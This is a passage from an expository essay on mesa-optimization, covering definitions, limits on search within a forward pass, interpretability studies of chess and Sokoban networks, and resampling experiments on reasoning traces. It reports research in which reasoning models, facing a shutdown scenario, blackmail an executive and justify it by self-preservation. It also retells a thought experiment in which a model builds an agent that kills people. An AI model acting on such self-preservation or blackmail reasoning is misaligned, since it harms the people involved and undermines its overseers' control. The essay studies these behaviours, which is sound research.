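*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also describes a gradual change inside networks. A chess grandmaster with one second to move relies on intuition shaped by years of slower calculation. The post predicts that networks use similar shortcuts and get better at them from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, with no point at which mesa-optimization begins. This scale differs from the first, because a weak network with a large scratchpad might plan further ahead than a strong one that has to answer in a single token. The post gives no way to decide which of the two does more mesa-optimization.

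The distinction between "direct" and "amortised" optimization keeps the idea of search without specifying where the search happens. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of another writer's taxonomy, describes a direct optimizer as one that works out the best option for an objective while it is running, and an amortised optimizer as one that applies a function it learned beforehand. It treats these as two ends of a spectrum. Each of the travel planner's forward passes evaluates a fixed function, so a single pass looks amortised, but the thirty passes together compare trips while the planner is running, which is closer to direct optimization.

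### A text predictor that sets up an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by Veedrac, is a story about a language model that seems safe. Its developers trained it mainly to predict text. It has no goals of its own and no memory between runs, and it can't think about anything for longer than one forward pass.

The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it to write code for each idea, and run the code. The owner decides not to run the script, but Veedrac imagines that it might have crashed or placed a lot of orders. Or some of the calls might have produced programs to coordinate the others, store their results and shut down the less organized ones. In this last case,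 a system evolves "around the model" and not inside it, and ends up killing people.

In Veedrac's account, the model writes a script that sets up an agent because that is a good answer to the question, and training made the model good at answering. The account doesn't assume a hidden motive. This case is a problem for both of the other views. The argument from reward training gives no reason to call the model a mesa-optimizer, because training never rewarded it for how the loop performed. In Tree of Thoughts, a programmer wrote the search, so it wasn't attributed to the model, but here the network wrote the search as text and a computer ran it.

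The story is a thought experiment. Its first step is plausible because language models can write programs that call language models. Veedrac offers no evidence for the later steps, in which many short, separate calls organize themselves into an efficient whole, and concedes that code tends to accumulate errors. The same thing is possible on a small scale. If asked for a better trip, a model could reply with a few lines of code that check all eight sets of stops. Running the code would find B and C without any search in the network or in a reasoning trace.

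### Where the definitions disagree

The table shows how each definition applies to three planners that recommend B and C.

| Definition | Writes out a trace | Recalls the answer from memory | Outside code runs a tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing system (Flint) | Yes, if it recovers from edits to its draft | Probably not, since there is no process to disturb | Yes, if the whole arrangement recovers |
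| Selection (Demski) | Yes, among trips | No | Yes, mostly in the code |
| Mesa-controller (Demski) | Yes, unless it is totally myopic | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear, since training produced only part of the strategy |
| Ability to plan (*Clarifying mesa-optimization*) | A little | Almost none | More, if the outside memory lets it plan further ahead |

The sharpest disagreement is about memorized answers. Demski counts memorized strategies as mesa-controllers because an effective one could do as much harm as a search. But a memorized answer fails Flint's test because nothing moves toward it, and it doesn't count as selection because nothing compares it with alternatives.

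The written trace causes less disagreement, but calling the planner an optimizing system doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer. Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't mention training, and a building crew meets it. Mesa-optimization also requires that a base optimizer found the system. For the planner, this requirement makes it matter again whether the network was trained only to predict text or was rewarded for whole traces.

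### The case for keeping the clause

The bottle cap example is the usual reason for requiring an internal search. Daniel Filan discussed it in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which helped motivate the 2019 paper's focus on internals. Filan gives Demski, who argues for a looser definition, between half and all of the credit for the example.

Flint can exclude the bottle cap without mentioning search. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule that someone moves outside has no tendency to return. But he counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system. His definition therefore still rules out the bottle cap, but it doesn't distinguish a ball that ends up in the right place from a planner that considers where to go.

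In a review of his own post, Filan wrote that it expresses the view that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". Someone who agrees has a reason to reject purely behavioural definitions, but this gives them no reason to require that the search happen "internally", because the workings of a sampling loop are also mechanical facts. Mechanical facts are harder to establish than behaviour. *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, calls finding a definition one of the group's core problems, and notes that even a good definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a system is optimizing.

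A better argument for the clause is that the location of a search predicts what will change it. The planner that writes its trace differs in this way from one that finishes its search in a single pass and writes only "Take B and C". Changing the budget in the prompt should affect both, because both have to read it. But if someone inserts a false cost partway through the trace, only the first planner uses that text to reach its answer.

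Changing the sampler also affects the two planners differently. Suppose a new setting gives each token a 99% chance of being acceptable, and neither planner can recover from a bad token. The planner that writes out its search in a thirty-token trace then gets the whole trace right about 74% of the time, while the one that searches inside the network and writes only a four-token answer gets it right about 96% of the time. Further training for brevity could remove the written search but leave the internal one intact. If the search is in a scaffold, retraining the network may change how it rates the options, but not the scaffold's rule for selecting among them.

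Demski could accept all of this, since he doesn't think there is one true distinction. Someone who wants to stop a harmful search needs to know where it is, but that doesn't mean a search has to be in a particular place to count as one.

Hubinger and colleagues had another reason for requiring search. They explain in a footnote that their ultimate worry is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and call this reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Search seems unnecessary, since Demski's guided missile pursues one target without comparing options. It may not be sufficient either, since a language model with the same weights can search for the best trip in one conversation and the worst in the next. A standard that training has put into the weights,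 such as rejecting any trip with three stops, could be consistent across conversations. It could distort the model's recommendations whether the model applied it in a written trace, in a single pass or in code it wrote for someone else to run.

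## How much search a network can do without writing

A planner that answers "Take B and C" without writing a trace has either compared the trips in its activations or reached the answer some other way. If a whole search fits in one forward pass, the written trace may be unnecessary, and the model could be a mesa-optimizer even on the narrowest reading of "internally". Otherwise, the search has to be spread over many passes, with text carrying results between them. The network's design sets a hard limit on how much search fits in one pass, but researchers have to measure what training finds within that limit.

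### Why a single position can't loop

A transformer that evaluates plans one after another within a single pass needs a separate copy of the evaluating circuit for each plan, as the LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's evolution analogy pointed out. Evaluating two plans at once at a single position also requires two copies, side by side in the same blocks.

The limit is looser across positions, because the same blocks run at all of them. If the prompt lists all eight sets of stops on separate lines, one copy of the circuit can score them in parallel, each at its own line. Later blocks then only have to find the highest score, which takes three rounds of pairwise comparison (four comparisons, then two, then one). If the prompt gives only the three stops and their prices, the network has to form the combinations itself and find positions at which to score them.

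Scoring every set at once soon becomes impractical, because each extra stop doubles the number of sets. Three stops make 8 sets and twenty make 1,048,576. A better method considers one stop at a time and, after each, updates a record of the best value obtainable for every budget from 0 to 5.

| Stops considered | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
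| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The 7 in the last row is the value of B and C together. Stop C costs 2 and is worth 3, which leaves 3 of the budget, and the row above shows that the best use of 3 is worth 4. Twenty stops need only twenty rows. But each row depends on the one before, so the network needs more steps in sequence, and extra width doesn't help.

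### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how many sequential steps a network can take. They break the network down into a circuit of very simple operations rather than counting layers, because it isn't clear what should count as a layer. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

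Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, so the total is 9.

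Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are more roundabout than others. The depth of a network *f* is therefore a minimum:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (longest path in *C*)

The definition requires the circuits to be of reasonable size, meaning polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that condition, a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute anything.

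The *opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of operations between consecutive interpretable points in the computation. Someone has to choose which points count as interpretable, and these are usually the tokens. An ordinary transformer ends every pass in a token, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass. A thirty-token trace can contain a chain up to thirty times as long, but only because the model writes a token after each pass. The measure therefore gives an upper limit on how many dependent steps the model can complete before it has to write.

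The paper gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. At the longest text each model accepts, the bound is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. For the largest, the formula is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Going from about a thousand tokens to 131,072 adds only 140 steps, or roughly 1%. A longer prompt gives the network many more positions to work at in parallel, but it hardly lengthens the chain.

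Depth doesn't always grow with a model's size either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that estimates the bound automatically, though it overstates the bound by about 28%. The program gave 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. That model had 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion were active for any one token. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the program gave 11,268.

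These figures can't be converted into a number of plans a model can compare. They are upper bounds, so a shallower circuit might do the same job, and each step is tiny. Checking that 4 plus 2 is more than 5 takes two operations in an ideal circuit, but a trained network might use a whole block for it, and much of a block's depth goes to adding long lists of numbers. A model with a bound of 11,662 may manage only a few dozen dependent steps of recognisable reasoning.

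The asymptotic results are more informative about design. A transformer's opaque depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length because each hidden state feeds the next. A transformer has to write to get such a long chain of computation, which is why its generated text is compared to a recurrent state.

On planning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about *Markov decision processes*. In these problems, each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and the planner must choose the actions that do best on average. An ordinary program can solve them in a reasonable time. But if conjectures that most complexity theorists accept are true, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve them in general. Brown-Cohen and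 colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

This argument is about what happens as problems grow, and it rules out nothing at any particular size. A trip with three stops is far too small for it to matter. It also concerns solving the hardest cases exactly, and a network could often produce good plans with less computation.

### Many paths at once

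A transformer can carry out some searches in its activations, without writing anything, using surprisingly few layers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes transformers trained to find paths through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, and the procedure extracted from the trained networks. For every point, the network keeps a set of the points reachable from it, and each layer enlarges all the sets at once by merging them. If each set covers everything within four links, merging it with the sets of its own members extends it to everything within eight. The number of points the network can search therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers.

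But the transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger, and neither adding parameters nor having them write out their search step by step fixed this. Training can fail to find a search that would fit in one forward pass, and a network that fails to learn a search internally won't necessarily learn to do it in writing. These networks were trained directly on graph search, so the result applies only loosely to general language models.

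Merging sets works because each point in the graph has its own position for storing its set. A planner about to write its answer may have to hold several candidate trips at a single position. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tests whether language models reason *in superposition*, meaning that their activations at one position encode several possible continuations at once.

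In one test, researchers fed QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, a blend of the vectors for the likely tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. If the model were considering several options at once, its layers should respond differently to a blend than to a single token. But the activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 out of a maximum of 1, and the difference disappeared within the first few layers.

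The blends were already rather lopsided, though, so there was often little superposition to lose. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, was 0.18, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two tokens. When the weight was spread more evenly, it was usually between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between important alternatives.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained existing models to replace their written steps with vectors, using Coconut, a published method. Each question gave a set of statements about invented categories and asked, for example, whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, got 99.0% right both with the vector steps and after the researchers removed them. The right answer was already dominant at the first step. The model had learned to get it from the question in one pass and then copy it through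 the later steps. GPT-2 trained to write its steps in words scored 85.3%.

A small language model did better without writing on a task that the method's inventors had designed to require exploring several paths. The researchers call this a shortcut. The result leaves open whether the model searched by following the chain of statements in that single pass, or instead picked up on some regularity in how the questions were made.

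Small models trained from scratch with vector steps, by contrast, showed signs of keeping several next steps open. They needed the vectors, since a two-layer model reached 94.5% accuracy with them and 13.8% without. Widening the vectors affected accuracy more than adding layers did. That fits the structural picture, because holding several candidates at once takes room that extra layers don't provide.

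### Language models that have to answer at once

A more direct approach is to forbid a language model to write its reasoning and see what it can still do. One informal test from the time of GPT-4-turbo used the simplest possible search, which is to score every option and pick the highest. Each option was a position and a short list of digits, and its score was the digit at that position, counting from 0. For example, (0, [1, 3, 2]) scores 1, (2, [2, 1, 3]) scores 3, and (1, [3, 2, 1]) scores 2, so the correct answer is the second option.

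The experimenter gave the task to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in three ways. In one, the models could explain before answering. In the other two, they had to reply with a single letter, and the instructions came either before or after the list. Both models did best when they could explain. When limited to a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't do the task at all, and GPT-4-turbo managed it to some extent, but only when the instructions came first.

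The order of the instructions and the list matters because a network that already has the instructions can score each option at that option's own position, reusing one scoring circuit. If the instructions come only after the list, the network has to do all the scoring in the last few positions.

However, GPT-4-turbo's failure in the full task may have come mostly from the lookup rather than the comparison, since it also had great difficulty looking up the digit for a single option when the instructions came last. The experimenter ran the test in a day with untuned prompts, and both models are now several generations old. The result is best taken as an early sign that language models could search more easily in generated text than internally.

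By December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had tested models on maths problems without letting them write any reasoning. He expressed the results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes. Stronger models have come out since, so current ones can probably do more.

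The model may have solved these problems without search, even though three and a half minutes is long enough for a person to try an approach, see that it fails and try another. It might have recalled a similar problem, or done in parallel several calculations that a person would do in sequence. A maths problem may also need a long calculation without any choice between alternatives. The figure is therefore better evidence of a limit on hidden search in these problems than of its presence.

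Models have far longer horizons when they can write. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated the same model's 50% horizon at 320 minutes in January 2026, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is about 70 to 90 times Greenblatt's figure. The comparison is very rough, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and the model could run programs and see their output as well as write. Still, with a gap this large, it is hard to believe that the network completes its search on long tasks without relying on the text. Most of those tasks probably need more dependent steps than the network can carry out in one forward pass.

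A planner with three stops, however, faces a tiny problem compared with what Opus 4.5 could solve without writing. A modern model could plausibly finish the whole search before it writes "A: value 5", in which case the written trace may not be where it made the decision.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Most direct evidence of optimization in activations comes from networks whose internal workings researchers can analyse in detail, and those are usually small and specialised. None of the networks in the rest of this section is a language model.

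In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next element in sequences of numbers from simulated physical systems. Each sequence followed its own rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the sequence instead of memorizing one during training. They hypothesized that training produces a small optimizer within the forward pass that fits a rule to the sequence so far and uses it to make the prediction.

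A simple case shows what that involves. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, and the network tries rules of the form "multiply by Φ". The two known steps go from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, so the error of a given Φ is

½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)²

If the network starts with Φ at 0 and takes one gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1, Φ becomes 1 and the prediction for the next number is 4. A second step takes Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6, and a third takes them to 1.75 and 7. The right answer is 8. In the experiments, the numbers are vectors, Φ is a matrix, and the error is Σ ½‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − Φ*s*ₜ‖².

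Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one such step, provided each position holds both the current element and the previous one. Trained networks with a single simplified layer had learned this procedure almost exactly, as could be seen in their weights. Deeper networks used a more complicated version, in which the layers also rescale the data so that later steps make more progress. In standard transformers with seven layers, the prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it would with seven steps of the theoretical method. The first layer had also learned to combine neighbouring elements, as the theory requires, without being built to do so.

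The evidence is strongest for the single-layer networks. For the deeper ones, it consists of matching error curves and *probes*, simple models trained to read information out of a network's activations. Another algorithm with similar errors could pass some of these tests.

If the account is right, the networks meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer fairly well. The options are the possible values of Φ, the objective is the squared error, and the search happens in a forward pass without generating text. The mesa-objective is almost the same as the training objective, since both reward accurate prediction of the next element. This leaves little room for the kind of wrong goal that the definition was meant to capture.

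The network chooses a rule for describing a sequence and does not plan. The LessWrong author who said that Claude optimizes "verbally" had set aside a result of this kind as too narrow, which seems fair as a judgement about planning. But these networks show that a transformer can run a loop of improvement within one pass, because each layer does one turn of the loop. Each turn needs its own set of weights, as the structural limit predicts.

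### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search. The researchers removed the search and used only the part of the network that proposes moves, which gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, this part of the network still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

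This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Jenner and colleagues could therefore look for a future move in the activations at the square where the piece would land. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

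To test this, they used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original board, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's second move had an average effect large enough to lower the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any unrelated square would lower it to about 37%.

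They also found a single attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in that head's attention pattern to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, would cut a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the player's move after next from the activations with 92% accuracy.

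The researchers chose puzzles that were likely to involve look-ahead. From 900,000, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller version of it didn't. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Following one line of play is also not a search in itself, because the network would have nothing to compare that line with.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a chess network represents more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, he disrupted the activations on the squares belonging to one line. The network often switched to the other, as one would expect if it had represented both. He also found traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, counting both players' moves, although at that distance his probes did only a little better than they would on a random network. How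 the network handled future moves varied a good deal with the kind of puzzle.

Together, these results come closest here to a search over plans in a single pass. The network represents moves it might make later, along more than one line of play, and these representations influence the move it chooses. How it scores one line against another remains unclear.

Leela's training makes this less surprising. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network learns to match how often a tree search visited each move. Training therefore compresses the results of that search into a single pass. In principle, developers could do something similar with a language model by training it to immediately give the answers it first reached by writing long traces.

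Sandmann and colleagues also found that the network can solve a problem internally and still play the wrong move. They read off the move each layer would have chosen if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer, but the network didn't output it. About 46% of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead was working as usual, and the network's separate estimate of who was winning favoured the right move in 97% of cases. The late layers seem to have been biased toward safer play, since most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that bias, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

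This complicates the 2019 definition, which doesn't specify how much a search's result must control the system's behavior. In these puzzles, something like a search found the winning move, and what looks like a learned habit overrode it. A language model may similarly work out in its activations which trip is best and then write down the more usual one.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and a good player has to plan. A series of papers examines a small network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner. The network is recurrent: it applies three layers three times for each move and carries its hidden state forward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that its 1.28 million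 parameters make it about a hundredth the size of the smallest GPT-2.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that probes of the network's hidden state could predict which way the boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations changed what the network did. When the network processed the starting position several times before moving, its plan became longer and more accurate. With six such extra steps, it solved 4.7% more levels.

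The network also learned to get this extra time by walking in circles. It often did this at the start of a level before touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Like a language model generating tokens, it got more computation by taking more steps, but its plan stayed in the hidden state and was not recorded on the board.

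The researchers couldn't say whether this was search. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't generate and compare plans, because they didn't find it holding several plans at once or attaching a value to any plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached a more positive conclusion about the same network design, describing a procedure that strongly resembles a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets in parallel.

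*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's weights more closely and showed that particular parts of the hidden state, called *path channels*, represent pushing a box in a particular direction at a particular square. Erasing the memory in these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, from boxes toward targets and from targets back toward boxes. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along the path and erase it, so a different path can replace it. The paper calls this a form of backtracking.

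When two paths for the same box compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the stronger path wins. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and both were active at first before one died out. After they removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active and the network couldn't settle on one. The earlier paper had looked for such simultaneous plans and not found them. In the main example, the network extends the competing routes over several rounds and chooses between them only during its second move. So even here the search doesn't fit into a single run of the network, and the hidden state carries it from one run to the next.

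Taufeeque and colleagues say that this establishes that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Unlike the in-context gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues describe, this network's search chooses actions in a world by comparing plans that the network builds itself. The network's objective differs slightly from the one it was trained on. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but the activations that represent a path's value don't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter routes finish growing first. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

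The word "explicitly" in the 2019 definition is also hard to apply to this example. The network represents the objective of reaching the targets in the activations that spread from them. It doesn't represent its preference for short routes, which comes from the speed at which paths grow and from fixed biases in how the channels compete. A strict reader could accept reaching the targets as a mesa-objective and regard the preference for short routes as a tendency, even though both affect which route the network picks.

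## Whether the written steps do the searching

If a network can compare three trips before it writes a word, the travel planner's trace might describe a choice the network has already made, or it might imitate how people write when they are choosing. The trace is a search only if each verdict follows from the costs and values of its candidate and the later steps depend on that verdict. Most experiments test the second condition by changing a trace and letting the model continue from there.

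For the travel planner, an experimenter could change "B and C: cost 5, value 7" to "B and C: cost 6, too much", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. A is now the only plan in the text that fits the budget, so a planner that relies on its text should write "Take A". If it writes "Take B and C", its answer didn't come from the written evaluation.

"Take A" wouldn't show how the planner chooses, though. A is the only plan left, so the planner would choose it whether it compares values or follows the rule "take the last plan that fits". To tell which it does, the experimenter can make a second edit that leaves B and C alone and changes "A: value 5" to "A: value 8". A planner that compares the written values will then choose A, and one that follows the rule will choose B and C.

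The planner may also catch the false cost. If it writes "Wait, 3 plus 2 is 5, so B and C fits", it has checked a verdict and reversed it, which is a normal part of a search. If it instead writes "Take B and C" without mentioning the rejection, the repair is harder to interpret. The network may have chosen B and C before it wrote anything. Or it may have reached the last step, where the written verdict conflicted with the prices in the prompt, and relied on the prices. In that case, the written verdict could still matter on a problem too long for the network to recompute in one pass.

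### Three ways to change a trace

Experimenters can delete or corrupt a step. They can also *resample* it by having the model generate many continuations from the point just before it.

| Intervention | On the travel planner | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove "A and C: cost 6, too much." | The model used the step, or the gap confused it | The step was unnecessary, or the model worked it out again |
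| Corrupt | Write "cost 6, too much" after "B and C" | The written verdict outweighed the prices in the prompt | The model had already decided, or it repaired the error |
| Resample | Return to the point before "B and C:" and generate many continuations | What the model happens to write here affects the outcome | Most continuations lead to the same answer |

Deleting a rejected candidate may leave the answer unchanged even in a real search. Once "B and C: cost 5, value 7" is in the text, the model no longer needs the failed attempt at A and C to choose it. That failure had its effect earlier, by leading the model to try B and C next. To detect that effect, the experimenter has to remove the rejected step and everything after it, then have the model write the rest again.

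### Sentences that change the outcome

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled the sentences of 20 traces one at a time. The traces came from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers chose ten competition-style mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

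At each sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started from the point before it. From the second group they used only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. The importance of *S* is the difference between the final answers in the two groups:

importance(*S*) = D_KL[ *p*(answer | a different sentence) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the planner ends with B and C 90% of the time after one sentence and 50% of the time after another. In all other cases it ends with A. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the second figure were 88% instead of 50%, the divergence would be about 0.002.

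Resampling sentences that plan, express doubt or retract an earlier conclusion changed the answer more than resampling sentences that recall facts or calculate. Calculations, which make up about a third of the sentences, looked most important under an older test that interrupts the trace and forces the model to answer at once. The results differ because a calculation can be necessary without involving a choice. After the planner has written "A and C:", it will almost certainly write "cost 6" next, so resampling "cost 6" changes little. Resampling "A and C:" might lead to a different series of candidates.

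This is fairly strong evidence that some of the search happens in the text. Both groups of continuations start from the same earlier text, so if the network had already determined its answer by that point, it would usually reach the same one whichever sentence came next. But Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model's answers vary. On a problem as easy as a trip with three stops, hardly any sentence might affect the answer.

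One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. As the model follows this reasoning from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, the share of continuations that end in the right answer steadily falls. In the thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then points out the conflict with its earlier answer, rechecks both calculations and explains that leading zeros don't count.

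To trace the links between these steps, the researchers blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time, at every layer, and measured how much its predictions for later sentences changed. This is like deleting a step, except that the words stay in the context. The strongest links ran from the decision to recheck the first answer to the conflict between the two answers, and from the conflict to the attempt to resolve it. One would expect these links if the model were using its verdicts. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.20, though it was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. The network was also never trained with part of its input blocked, so some of the measured effect may come from the blocking.

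### Ideas that come back and edits that fail

After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, so the deletion seems to have had no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's *resilience*, and they compute the sentence's importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

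In their main scenario, a model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences declaring a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, about as small as the shift from 90% to 88% in the planner example. Sentences setting out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to say the affair will come out, mattered more.

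So a trace can contain a stated objective that has very little effect on what is selected, much like the variable named "my_utility" in Filan's maze program. Macar and colleagues call this a null result and don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part. They measured only the text, and the network could represent the motive in a way these sentences don't reveal.

The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into the model's reasoning traces, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical objection. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's other traces. These insertions had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model itself generate many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and for some kinds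 of sentence blackmail disappeared.

The difference probably comes from how well the inserted sentence fits its context. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can follow a remark about who holds a keycard, and the model keeps discussing the keycard. In one resampled case, the model had been considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After the inserted sentence "However, that's speculative", it moved on to considering writing to the board.

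The planner test described earlier uses the less reliable kind of edit, because a model that can add 3 and 2 would almost never write "cost 6" unprompted. A better test would resample the step many times and pick out the traces in which the planner rejected B and C for a reason it generated itself, such as too much driving. If those traces end in "Take A" and the others end in "Take B and C", the written verdict determines the final choice.

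Handwritten edits may work better on mathematics problems, though. When Macar and colleagues repeated the comparison there, the model ignored 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of resampled ones, compared with about 25% and 11% in the blackmail scenario. They counted only the immediate reaction, in the 128 characters after the insertion, so these figures don't measure how often an edit changed the final answer.

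The text can also carry an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the rate usually rose gradually over the whole trace. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often.

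In this experiment, the hint affected which steps the model wrote, and those steps then led a model without the hint to the same answer. Part of the selection in a written search can therefore be hidden even when the written steps affect the answer. Something similar may happen when the travel planner's network picks which sets of stops to write down.

A model can backtrack without writing words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through a series of vectors. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. In 72% of those switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option worded most like the question, compared with 25% by chance. When a model writes "Wait", its activations may therefore have already shifted to a different answer, and only resampling can show whether writing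 the word changes the outcome.

### Verdicts that ignore their evidence

Resampling shows whether later steps depend on a verdict, but a trace can pass that test even when its verdicts contradict the evidence it gives for them. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* contains the most detailed check of this first link. Its hardest task, cryptarithm, gives a few equations in which symbols stand for digits. The solver has to work out which digit each symbol represents, which operation each operator sign represents, and whether the numbers are written backwards. A program that tries assignments with backtracking answers about 71% of these puzzles.

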